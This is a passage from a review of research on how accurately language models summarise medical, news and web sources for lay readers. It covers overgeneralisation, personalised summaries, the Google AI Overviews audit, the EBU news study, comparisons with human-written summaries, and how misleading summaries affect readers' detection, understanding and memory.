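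The study's own figures make this objection stronger than Grawitch claims. A generic is in the present tense by definition, so a summary that just changes "lowered" to "lowers" counts as generalised. The paper breaks the results down by type for the four older models. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present, so tense seems to have determined the count.

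House style probably also explains part of the gap between the models and the medical abstracts. Leading medical journals tend to prefer the past tense for results, and generalised conclusions appeared in only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts, compared with 88 of the 100 from general science journals.

A change of tense does not always matter to a lay reader. "Drug A lowers blood pressure in adults aged 60 to 75 over 12 weeks" is hardly worse than the same sentence with "lowered", because people run trials to learn what a drug will do for later patients. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that the public wants to know what results mean now. "Drug A lowers blood pressure" is worse because it omits the age range and the period. Such shifts to a generic were also common in the study, and in seven of the eight combinations they were at least as common as shifts of tense. But 4.85 is better read as a measure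 of how much models loosen a source's wording than of how often they mislead readers.

The study also didn't compare the models' summaries with human writing for lay readers. *Journal Watch* is for physicians, who have reason to want the dose and the patient group, and the prompts didn't mention lay readers. Peters and Chin-Yee note that other professionals, such as university press officers, may have stronger incentives to hype research. The models might have looked better in a comparison with press releases. Because the study never varied the audience, it can't show how much writing for lay readers adds to the risk.

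### Do newer models still do it?

All ten models in the study are now old, and no one appears to have repeated it directly on current ones. Peters and Chin-Yee reported that newer models generalised more than older ones, but this trend depended heavily on LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. ChatGPT-4.5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, did better than GPT-4 Turbo. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on a single article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the same generalisations, but describes this as an informal check.

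The closest recent evidence comes from a harder task, in which systems read many sources and write a report with citations. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven such systems in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. For each main conclusion in a report, one software agent collected supporting passages from the cited documents, and another looked for passages that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A model judge then scored from 1 to 5 how far the conclusion overstated the evidence, and the researchers treated a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. On the largest of their four question sets, 27% of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol reached that level, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

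So overstatement persists, but the ranking has changed, since Claude models overstated least in the 2025 study. The rates probably don't carry over to a summary of one trial report, because these systems had to reconcile conflicting sources and some opened few of the pages they cited (only 19% for GPT-5.6 Luna). A model that summarises a supplied source is given the whole text.

### Adding explanations

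An early study of lay summaries suggests that explanations account for much of what a source-only check would flag. In *Understanding Faithfulness and Reasoning of Large Language Models on Plain Biomedical Summaries*, Fang, Dai and Karimi (2024) had seven models write plain summaries of 25 biomedical articles, and two doctors checked the 1,445 sentences. Between 3% and 17% of each model's sentences contained something that the article didn't support. Fewer than 5% of any model's sentences were both unsupported and untrue, so most of the unsupported sentences from the model with the highest rate were true.

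Fang and colleagues also measured abstractiveness, the share of a summary's word sequences that do not appear in the source. More abstractive summaries tended to have a larger share of unsupported sentences. The correlation was 0.37 to 0.43 for true additions but only 0.20 to 0.24 for untrue ones (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Summaries that were easier to read also had more true additions. One would expect this pattern if models that write more plainly also explain more.

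This evidence does not show that rewording causes errors. The 175 summaries came from seven very different models, one of which, Flan-T5, mostly copied sentences from the article. A model that copies will look faithful even if it has other faults. The models are also several generations old.

A true explanation can still mislead a reader about the source. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked a chatbot about a review of health programmes in childcare settings. The chatbot explained what such programmes often include. This explanation may have been accurate, but it made the programmes sound effective. The review had found little or no effect on children's diet or physical activity, and the participant then chose answers that contradicted this finding.

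### Fitting the text to one reader

That participant was one of 50 people without medical training in Chan and colleagues' study of personalised lay summaries. Each first read three expert-written lay summaries of Cochrane reviews. They then asked a chatbot questions about three other reviews and, for each review, read a model-written summary tailored to their questions. After every summary, they answered comprehension questions and rated its quality.

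Participants scored higher on comprehension in the personalised half of the study, averaging 9.83 out of 12 compared with 9.03 in the other half. With personalised summaries, 27 people did better and 13 did worse. Participants also rated these summaries higher on all nine qualities in the questionnaire, with the biggest gain for explaining unfamiliar concepts. This is evidence in favour of lay summaries by models, and the risks have to be weighed against it.

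But the comparison has several weaknesses. Everyone read the experts' summaries first, so practice may have helped with the later ones. The personalised summaries were shorter, averaging 285 words against 398, and their readers had already spent time asking about the topic. Of the 83 people who completed the first stage, 33 did not finish the study, and people who liked the format may have been more likely to stay. The ratings also had almost no correlation with comprehension.

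A separate part of the study measured what personalisation does to accuracy. Here the researchers could hold the model and the source constant and change only what the prompt said about the reader. They first asked for an ordinary lay summary. Then they added the reader's answers to a survey about their background, health knowledge and interests, either as a list or as a short life story in the first person. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

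| Information about the reader | Faithfulness of simplification claims | Factuality of explanation claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.976 | 0.642 |
| Survey answers as a list | 0.952 | 0.509 |
| Survey answers as a personal backstory | 0.923 | 0.488 |

With the backstory, GPT-5.2's shortfall from a perfect faithfulness score roughly tripled, from 0.024 to 0.077. The researchers tested six ways of personalising summaries on five models, and in all 30 combinations both faithfulness and factuality were lower than in the same model's ordinary lay summaries. For three of the five models, factuality was better with the backstory than with the list. The problem therefore seems to lie in tailoring generally, perhaps because addressing someone's interests requires going beyond what the source covers.

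To score an explanation claim for the factuality column, software searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and retrieved five short passages. GPT-5.2 then judged whether they supported the claim fully (1 point), partly (half a point) or not at all. A claim can fail this test and still be true. For example, a search for "high blood pressure strains the heart" might return five trial abstracts that don't state this because it is well known. A tip for someone caring for an elderly parent may not appear in the research literature.

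The score for ordinary lay summaries suggests that the passages often fail to confirm true claims. If every unconfirmed claim were false, roughly a third of the medical background that GPT-5.2 supplies would be wrong, which is hard to believe of a strong model writing about common illnesses. The drop from 0.642 for ordinary summaries to 0.488 for tailored ones shows that tailored summaries contain more background that five passages can't confirm. Some of it is presumably false, but the score doesn't measure how much.

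The drop in faithfulness is easier to interpret, because the judge only had to compare each claim with the abstract. On a sample of 77 claims, the judge agreed with the majority of three medical annotators 91% of the time. However, another model had first sorted the claims into simplifications and explanations, and trained people often disagree about which is which. Any explanations it mislabeled would have counted as unfaithful simplifications. Because tailored summaries contain more explanations, such errors could explain part of the drop.

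### Simplifying without condensing

A lay summary both simplifies and shortens its source, and most studies can't separate the errors caused by simplifying from those caused by shortening. PLABA comes close to doing so. In its main task, systems rewrote each abstract one sentence at a time. They could split sentences but not merge them. The rules also let them drop sentences, but the systems that worked sentence by sentence never did. The systems therefore had to simplify everything and had little opportunity to shorten it.

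Under these conditions, the best systems were about as accurate as people. In the second round of judging in 2023, a system that used GPT-3.5 scored 97.7 out of 100 for accuracy, while four sets of human rewrites averaged 96.2. The raters did not know which rewrites were human. They judged accuracy on only three sentences from each of 40 abstracts, but the result is impressive for a model that is now obsolete, and it is evidence against the idea that plain language is dangerous in itself.

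In 2024 the raters judged every sentence of 400 abstracts. Ondov and colleagues compared the scores across abstracts and found no conflict between accuracy and simplicity; the correlation was slightly positive. Some of the results do look like a trade-off. The most accurate entry scored 97.7 for accuracy but only 48.8 for simplicity, while the best entry overall, which used GPT-4o, scored 93.1 and 92.3. The question remains open because weak systems that did badly at both could have masked a trade-off among the strong ones.

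Even the best system of 2023 once made up a full set of results, including that 61.4% of the women in a study had neck and shoulder pain. The source sentence said only that the study had involved 308 women who had a medical examination a month after giving birth. Ondov and colleagues think the layout of the prompt caused the error. The prompt showed the model pairs of original and simplified sentences, and the model, which could not yet see the rest of the abstract, continued the pattern by making up another pair. The error came from the set-up and had little to do with writing for lay readers.

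If models can simplify accurately when they keep every sentence, much of the loosening of claims that Peters and Chin-Yee found may come from condensing. A writer with only 100 words has to choose which qualifications to keep, whoever the reader is. This is only an inference, because the two studies measured accuracy differently. PLABA's raters asked whether the points in a rewrite matched those in the source, and may well have accepted a change of tense that Peters and Chin-Yee would have counted as loosening.

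The direct test is to give one model the same source twice and change only the audience. *Faithful by Design*, a 2026 benchmark, compared summaries for patients with summaries for professionals and found only a slight difference. Chan and colleagues ran a similarly controlled experiment, but they compared one kind of lay summary with another, so their results support only the narrower conclusion that tailoring a lay summary to an individual lowers its scores on automatic checks.

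The claim that an ordinary lay summary contains more errors than a professional one rests mostly on inference. Each step of simplification can introduce errors, and most steps have real examples, but nobody has counted the errors step by step. Writing for a lay audience may itself add little risk. Lay summaries would still need more care than professional ones, because a patient who reads that dulaglutide is "effective and safe" may not know to ask at what dose and for whom, as a physician could.

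## How often do summaries of credible sources contain unsupported claims?

The largest recent audit, which covered web search, found that about one claim in nine was unsupported. Other studies report problems in anything from 1% of summaries to 45% of answers. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted and what they checked it against, so a low figure and a high one can both be right. Few studies look at lay summaries of a single trusted source.

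### Google's AI Overviews

Google places short machine-written answers, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results, with links to the pages they draw on. Google says more than 2 billion people see them. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, which produced 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into atomic claims, compared 98,020 of them with the text of the pages each overview cited, and gave each claim one of five labels.

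| Label | Meaning | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague | The pages support the claim only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. (a page gave that time for 2025) |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (another page has 2023) |
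| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the pages describe a flyby) |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival |

Claims labelled clear or vague count as supported, and the remaining 11.0% do not. The cited pages contradicted or disagreed about 4.1% of all claims and did not address 7.0% (the sum differs because of rounding). The label "omitted" is confusing because it describes something the overview added rather than left out.

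Two people then relabelled 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and resolved their disagreements. The model's label matched theirs in 98 cases, including all 60 claims it had marked as ambiguous, incorrect or omitted. This is good evidence that the flagged claims conflicted with the text the model had, or were missing from it.

The check is less informative about the claims that the model accepted. Both mismatches were among these claims, and in both the model overrated the support. The sample contained only 20 clear claims to represent nearly 83,000, and one error in 20 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from below 1% to about 25%. Some of those errors would not affect the total, since a claim labelled clear that should have been labelled vague still counts as supported. But the true share of unsupported claims could be higher than 11%.

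The unsupported share could also be lower, because the model did not have all the text. The software that collected the pages skipped social-media and video sites, including YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, which were among the five sites the overviews cited most. About 60% of the incorrect and omitted claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If the skipped pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, since a claim that one cited page contradicts is still unsound even if a video repeats it.

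Other pages had changed by the time the software reached them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category counted as supported, mainly because many were weather forecasts that the sites had since updated. Xu and colleagues treat these mismatches as false alarms.

The unsupported share also depends on the standard for support. The claim about when the 2026 Oscars would end was labelled vague rather than unsupported, although the page gave the time for a different year. A stricter rule that accepts only what follows from the source would reject many such claims. If it rejected all of them, the unsupported share would be 15.4%.

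The model that split up the overviews was instructed to leave out advice, recommendations and generic statements. The audit would therefore probably miss advice in a health overview to ask for a treatment that its sources did not recommend, as well as some of the overgeneralisations that Peters and Chin-Yee counted.

### Did better sources help?

Xu and colleagues also tested whether overviews that cited more credible sites reported them more faithfully. They used existing credibility ratings from 0 to 1 that combine the views of experts and the public. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The correlation between the credibility of the sources and the share of supported claims was only about 0.045, so differences in credibility accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in support (0.045 squared). A link to Reuters therefore helps a reader judge the cited article,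 but gives almost no indication of whether the overview matches it.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a good source does not guarantee a faithful summary, but only 60.5% of the cited links had a credibility rating. The rated links averaged 0.732, compared with 0.645 for links on the first page of ordinary results, so the audit had relatively few poor sources to compare with the good ones, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. The finding also doesn't show what would happen if Google changed its sources, although Xu and colleagues think that better sources alone are unlikely to reduce the error rate much.

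The subject of the search seems to have mattered more. The cited pages supported 94.8% of claims in overviews about health, the highest share, followed by politics (93.7%) and science (91.8%). Xu and colleagues suggest that Google may apply stricter requirements to sensitive subjects, and that more authoritative text is available on them. The health figure comes from only 74 overviews, because more than a third of all the overviews were about sport.

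In a larger sample of 880 business and finance overviews, the cited pages did not support 8.6% of the claims. The searches behind them followed the day's trends, so the figure may not apply to summaries of loan agreements or pension documents.

### From claims to whole summaries

Readers see whole summaries, and a summary with many claims has many chances to go wrong. The overviews contained about 13 claims on average. If every claim had an 11% chance of being unsupported, and an error in one claim made an error in the next no more or less likely, the chance that all 13 were supported would be

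0.89¹³ ≈ 0.22.

About 78% of overviews would then contain at least one unsupported claim. The actual share among the overviews that Xu and colleagues checked was 58.1%.

The real figure is lower partly because errors cluster. One mistake can make several claims wrong, as when a model confuses the drug group with the placebo group and gets every result in the summary wrong. In the audit, 64 overviews had no supported claims. Overviews with any unsupported claims had 2.5 of them on average, compared with about 1.8 if errors were independent. For the same total number of errors, clustering leaves more overviews without any.

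The share of overviews containing an error could range from 11% to 100%, depending on how the errors are distributed. It would be 11% if every claim in the affected overviews were wrong, and 100% if the errors were spread as evenly as possible, because the average is 1.4 errors per overview.

Differences in length also lower the share of overviews that contain an unsupported claim. If half the overviews made 3 claims and half made 23, the average would still be 13, but only 61% would contain an unsupported claim, even with independent errors, because so many of the short ones would have none. The real overviews varied less than this overall, though the longest made 64 claims. Length therefore explains some of the gap between 78% and 58%, and clustering presumably explains much of the rest.

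The next table gives the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim if errors are independent. The lowest rate comes from Chan and colleagues' study, where the simplification claims in GPT-5.2's ordinary lay summaries scored 0.976 for faithfulness.

| Unsupported claims | 5 claims | 13 claims | 30 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (the audit's main result) | 44% | 78% | 97% |
| 5.3% (the audit's most generous reading) | 24% | 51% | 80% |
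| 2.4% (GPT-5.2's simplification claims) | 11% | 27% | 52% |

If errors cluster in certain summaries, the true shares of summaries with unsupported claims would usually be smaller. Even so, a low error rate per claim can leave many summaries with at least one unsupported claim. If errors were independent, a publisher would need a rate of about 0.4% per claim to keep 95% of its 13-claim summaries free of them.

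### Leaderboards

For its ranking, Vectara gives each model an article to summarise and reports the share of summaries that its detection software flags. The rates above 10% mentioned earlier are therefore not directly comparable with the 11% in the audit of AI Overviews, which is a share of claims. If Vectara's summaries also made 13 claims each, and errors were independent, 10% of summaries would correspond to only 0.8% of claims.

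Some of that difference is probably real, because summarizing one complete article is easier than combining about eight web pages, as a search engine does. Vectara can also check the summary against the exact text that the model saw. But some of the difference may come from how the summaries were checked, because software that judges a whole summary at once can miss an error that a claim-by-claim check would find.

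FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, also judges whole responses, but it reports the share that pass. Three language models check whether the supplied document supports everything in each response. They also reject responses that don't properly address the request, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by copying one sentence from the document. Unhelpful responses can therefore lower a model's score even if they contain no unsupported claims, so subtracting the score from 100% does not give a hallucination rate.

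Other leaderboards measure something different. AA-Omniscience, from the firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions without supplying a source. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 6 wrong and declines the other 4 has a hallucination rate of 60%, although it gave a wrong answer to only 6% of the questions.

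That test partly measures a model's memory and how readily it guesses. Memory matters much less when the source is supplied, and the score can't show how often a model that guesses readily would fill gaps in a source.

### News questions

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is the broadest test by human judges. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC worked with public broadcasters in 18 countries to put 30 questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages without knowing which assistant had written each one.

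They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. An issue was significant if it could materially mislead a reader or otherwise seriously affect the answer. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants combined.

The 45% includes problems other than unsupported claims. The most common problem was sourcing, in 31% of answers. This category includes claims that the cited page does not support, but also answers with no sources at all. Important context was missing from 14% of answers, and 20% had significant accuracy problems. The journalists judged accuracy against the facts as well as the sources. In one case, Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The answer was arguably faithful to a trustworthy source, but it was about 19 years out of date.

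Many of the accuracy problems would count as unsupported claims by any definition. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", but the Spanish broadcaster's article had suggested a lack of "preparation". The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) includes an answer that gave seven as the number of bird flu cases in "the UK and Europe", when seven was the figure for the UK alone. Among answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with the quotes, some of which appeared to be invented.

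Two of the errors concerned the law. Britain was about to ban the sale and supply of disposable vapes, not their purchase, but Gemini's answer to the BBC was that buying them would be illegal. Perplexity's answer to Czech Radio was that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor expressly permits it. Both answers were worded simply and confidently, and a lay reader who acted on either could make a serious mistake. The study did not report a separate error rate for legal questions.

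The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Among its own answers in the two rounds, the share with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. That fall is too large to be chance, but the conditions also changed. The first round used paid versions of some assistants, and the second had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, which could be chance.

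No later round of the study seems to have appeared. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the tests, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. The study also had no human comparison, so it can't show how many articles by journalists would have passed the same review.

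### Do people do better?

The evidence suggests that models often write lay summaries of medical research at least as well as the researchers who usually write them. But the studies measure different things, and some comparisons are unfair to the researchers.

*ChatGPT-4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain-Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) compared the published lay summaries of 18 recent Cochrane reviews with summaries ChatGPT-4o wrote from the reviews' abstracts. Two members of a Cochrane editorial group and 11 lay people rated the summaries without knowing who had written them.

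The raters gave ChatGPT-4o a median of 9 out of 10 for how well the summary informed them, compared with 8 for the human authors. For readability, the medians were 10 and 8. The raters considered the model's summary good enough to submit in 64% of assessments, and the human one in 36%. The Cochrane raters also used a checklist, which included an item relevant to overgeneralisation. They found that the model had described the limitations of the evidence sufficiently in 64% of cases, compared with 36% for the human authors.

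These ratings do not measure how many claims were unsupported, because the raters did not compare every statement in each summary with the review. A fluent but invented sentence might even have raised the score for information. Several early versions of the prompt had also led ChatGPT to hallucinate, leave things out or change the meaning, and Ágústsdóttir and colleagues revised it until the output was consistently accurate in their own tests. The trial's results therefore reflect a carefully developed prompt, and someone who pastes in an abstract and asks for a summary may get worse results.

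*Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research* (Rinderknecht, 2025) comes closer to measuring accuracy. It used 204 articles from the journal *Cancers*, which requires authors to supply a lay summary. ChatGPT wrote two more summaries of each article from its title, abstract and keywords. Two experts scored the accuracy of each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing its origin. Among the author-written summaries, 12% received a score below 4 from at least one expert, compared with 1% or 2% of ChatGPT's, depending on the prompt.

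The comparison is fairer than most because it uses the same articles throughout. But the accuracy scale combines errors with omissions, so an author could lose points for leaving something out. The authors' summaries also had less room for detail, with a median of 117 words compared with 139 for ChatGPT's. The experts judged every summary against the abstract, which was ChatGPT's main source, while the authors knew the whole study.

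*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a study of cancer research, used five models to check the atomic claims in two sets of summaries, one of scientific summaries written by models and one of lay summaries written by people. The models' summaries scored 88.9% for faithfulness, and the human ones scored 61.6%. A majority of the five judges classed 9.6% of the claims in the models' summaries as hallucinations, compared with 40.6% in the human ones.

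These figures do not show that people invent four times as much as models do, mainly because the two groups worked from different material. The models were given a title and abstract, and the judges checked claims against that same text. The human authors could draw on the full paper, so a true result would count as a hallucination if the abstract didn't mention it.

The type of summary also differed. Lay summaries explain background that a scientific summary can leave out. In You and Guo's sample of human-written lay summaries, roughly three sentences in ten were explanations with no counterpart in the abstract. Stenzl and colleagues think that added context explains much of the gap.

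The summaries also covered different papers. The models summarised abstracts about prostate cancer, while the human summaries came from a general collection of biomedical papers that mentioned cancer and patients. All five judges were also among the ten models that had written summaries, so they may have rated prose like their own more highly. The study had models write lay summaries too, but left them out of its main comparison. A fair test would compare those with human lay summaries of the same papers, and check both against the full text.

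### Why the figures do not share a scale

| Study | What the percentage counts | Checked against | Checked by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Unsupported claims | Cited web pages | A model | 11.0% |
| Vectara | Summaries flagged | The supplied article | Detection software | 3.3% to over 10% |
| EBU | Answers with a significant issue | Sources and known facts | Journalists | 45% |
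| Rinderknecht | Summaries that either expert scored below 4 | The abstract | Two experts | 1–2% for ChatGPT, 12% for authors |
| Stenzl and colleagues | Unsupported claims | Title and abstract | Five models | 9.6% for models' scientific summaries, 40.6% for human lay ones |
| Fang and colleagues | Sentences with unsupported content | The article | Two doctors | 3% to 17%, depending on the model |

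The arithmetic above can convert a rate for claims into a rough rate for summaries, but no similar calculation can correct for differences in the other columns. Checking summaries against the full paper instead of the abstract could turn many "hallucinations" into supported claims, and nobody can tell how many without redoing the checks. The checker's instructions matter just as much, as the literal and lenient judges of the same clinical notes showed.

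Of these measurements, Chan and colleagues' test of GPT-5.2 is probably the closest to having a recent model write an ordinary lay summary of a trusted source. The result suggests that about 2% of the claims that restate the source are unfaithful to it, so as many as a quarter of summaries with 13 such claims could contain an error. That estimate relies on a model as the judge and on abstracts of Cochrane reviews, and a long report or a legal document could be harder to summarize faithfully. It also excludes background information that the model adds.

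## Do lay readers notice, and what do the errors do to them?

Suppose someone reads the invented summary of drug A, with its unsupported sentence about strokes. She may not notice that the trial never measured strokes. Understanding the summary well doesn't protect her, because a reader who takes in every sentence also takes in the false one. She may then act on it, for instance by asking her doctor for drug A to avoid a stroke. Most studies look at only one of these outcomes, whether readers notice the error, understand the summary or act on it. The evidence on noticing comes from small experiments, in which readers did badly unless something pointed them to the right passage. There is better evidence that a false detail in a summary can change what people remember, but almost no evidence on whether anyone comes to harm.

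### Spotting an error

The stroke sentence is fluent and plausible, so a lay reader could discover the problem only by comparing it with the source. The easiest test therefore gives the reader both texts. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) did this with 20 people, most of them from a university-affiliated council of patients and families. The participants answered questions about doctors' notes with the help of GPT-4 summaries that contained real errors. In one example, the summary mentioned extra tests to monitor blood pressure, but in the note the doctor recorded the patient's high blood pressure as stable and asked for no such tests.

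For half the questions, readers could also hover over a phrase in the summary to highlight the matching passage in the note. They answered 70% of the questions correctly with these links and 12.5% (5 of 40) without them. Random guessing would have scored about 3%, because readers had to tick every correct option out of five and no others. The same readers got 75% right without links when doctors had verified the summaries, so the question format was not the main difficulty.

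Readers reported about the same confidence with and without the links, so those who got nearly everything wrong felt roughly as sure as those who got most things right. This suggests that readers' confidence is a poor guide to whether a summary has misled them.

The 12.5% is not a general detection rate, because Kambhamettu and colleagues wrote deliberately tricky questions about the erroneous passages and scored the answers rather than asking whether anything looked wrong. A reader might have noticed a mismatch and still chosen the wrong answer. But checking the source was relatively easy, because a typical note was only about 300 words long. Finding the relevant passage in a full trial report would take far more effort.

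Most readers of a summary do not have the source open beside it. The Pew Research Center reported in July 2025 that people who see an AI summary in Google's results click on links less often, a finding cited in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents. *Design AI-Generated Summaries for Online Video Platforms* reports a similar effect from a randomised experiment on a video platform, where one kind of summary reduced views of both science and humanities videos because it gave people the information they would otherwise have watched the videos to get. Another kind made people curious and drew more of them to the humanities videos, but it reduced engagement with the science ones.

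Links to sources therefore protect fewer readers than they appear to, because someone who never opens the pages cited in one of Google's AI Overviews cannot tell which of its claims those pages fail to support.

### Understanding the summary

A faithful summary can still confuse people, so researchers also test comprehension. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) ran a large comparison of this kind in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* They used GPT-4 to write six summaries of each of 50 biomedical abstracts that already had human-written lay summaries. One prompt gave no special instructions, and the other five each stressed simplicity, informativeness, coherence, faithfulness, or all four.

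The 150 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and none had medical training or graduate-level biology. After reading a summary, they answered three multiple-choice questions about why the researchers did the study, how they did it and what they found. They also rated the summary for simplicity and coherence. The summary then disappeared, and participants wrote down what they remembered. Finally, they saw it again next to the abstract and rated its faithfulness, its informativeness and the background it provided.

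None of the six versions of GPT-4's summaries was rated significantly higher than the human summaries on any quality, and only one was rated significantly lower, and only for background. Yet people answered significantly more of the multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human summaries. GPT-4's summaries had scored better on readability formulas, which rely on features such as word and sentence length. The paper's discussion reports that the human summaries also had an advantage on free recall, but its results show no significant difference.

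It isn't clear why the human summaries worked better. They were shorter, which may have made the answers easier to find. Another model, LLaMA 3, wrote the questions, and the methods section doesn't specify which text it used. If it used the human summaries, the questions would have favored them. Many participants may also have been careless, since only 459 of 1,346 complete responses passed the attention and timing checks. However, Guo and colleagues found broadly similar patterns among those 459. Nobody counted the errors in the summaries, so the study can't show that unsupported claims caused the difference.

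The result may not apply to newer models either. Readers in Chan and colleagues' study understood personalised model-written summaries better than expert-written ones, although the order of the tasks may have contributed to the difference.

Ratings from lay readers carry some information. In the stricter subset, a one-standard-deviation increase in faithfulness rating was associated with about five percentage points more correct answers. This could mean that faithful summaries are easier to understand, or just that people give higher ratings to texts they have understood. In Chan and colleagues' study, however, ratings barely tracked comprehension. A publisher who asks readers whether a summary was clear and accurate will therefore learn whether they liked it, but probably not whether it was right. Self-assessed expertise was no better a guide, since participants who called themselves experts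 on a topic scored lowest on the multiple-choice questions.

### How broadly readers take a claim

An overgeneralisation matters more if readers take the broad wording at face value. Peters, Chin-Yee and three colleagues tested this in *Generics in science communication* with 192 lay people, 240 experts and two models. They presented each of 18 research conclusions as a generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, and with a hedge (such as "might" or "the study suggests"). Participants rated on five-point scales how credible each conclusion was and how widely it applied, from only the people studied to all people.

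The table shows how far ratings of the generic versions differed from those of lay people.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Lay people interpreted the generics more broadly, and believed them more readily, than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. The small groups of other scientists and other experts did not differ significantly from lay people. Both models gave higher ratings on average than any human group. When asked at the end of the survey for the best way to report a statistically significant finding of medium size, 64% of the people preferred "this study suggests" and only 6% preferred the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was the easiest wording for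 non-experts.

In these results, the past tense lowered ratings of how widely a conclusion applied by 0.36 points across all participants, including the models, so tense does affect how people read a claim. But changing from the generic to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than lay people's. An editor who changes "lowers" to "lowered" may therefore narrow the claim more for a scientist than for a patient. Stating the age range and the period seems safer than relying on readers to infer a limit from the tense.

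Careful wording did not always make a finding less believable. Participants found the past tense very slightly more credible than the generic. They found hedged versions somewhat less credible, but several objected specifically to "might", which they found too vague to be informative.

The study does not show that lay people were wrong. They saw single sentences with no details of the research behind them, so there was no correct rating. Some of the findings may well apply widely. The lay group also included people with bachelor's degrees, many of them in science. Readers with less education might differ from the experts more, or in a different way.

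### What a false detail does to memory

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested whether a false summary can override what people have seen. Participants watched an animated video of a car that turned at a junction and hit a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction and others a yield sign. A day or two later they read a summary of the video, then chose which of the two signs they had seen. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary chose correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one.

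SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) explains that the researchers edited the model-written summaries to introduce this mistake, so that people who had seen one sign read about the other. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a plausible error, but not how often such errors occur.

Guessing between two options would give 50%, so a score of about 45% could mean that the false summary left nearly everyone unsure, or that it convinced about half of them while the rest trusted their memory. Since 96.6% of people correctly remembered whether it was day or night, they had not simply forgotten the video. The 39-point gap may overstate the damage, because the accurate summary may have reminded people of the right sign, and the comparison does not show what they would have remembered without a summary.

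People made this kind of memory error long before language models existed. SmarterArticles describes experiments from 1978 in which Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues showed 1,242 people slides of an accident. Misleading information about a stop or yield sign made their memory less accurate. The new experiment shows that a summary in the style of a language model can have the same effect.

It is less certain how far this applies to text. The participants saw a short video once and could not go back to it, whereas readers can reread a written source if they have doubts. But the participants had seen the original, while most people who read a lay summary have never read the source and so have no memory of it to check a false claim against. They might still reject a claim that conflicts with something they know about their health. Choosing between two road signs does not test this.

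*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the case of a trusted text. The researchers showed 180 people an article. Some then read an honest or a misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, and a control group did neither. False information in the chatbot conversations led to more false memories. People who received misleading summaries or chats also retained less of the article's true information and were less confident about what they remembered, the Deccan Herald reported. The researchers planted these errors too, and designed them to mislead.

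People may not realise that a summary has influenced them. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 278 people on Amazon's AI summaries of product reviews. Both the summaries and the original reviews changed participants' opinions of the products, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. Participants said they preferred the reviews, but often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them. Surveys of trust in AI summaries are therefore risky to rely on, because someone who reports little trust may still have changed their mind.

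### Labels, warnings and highlights

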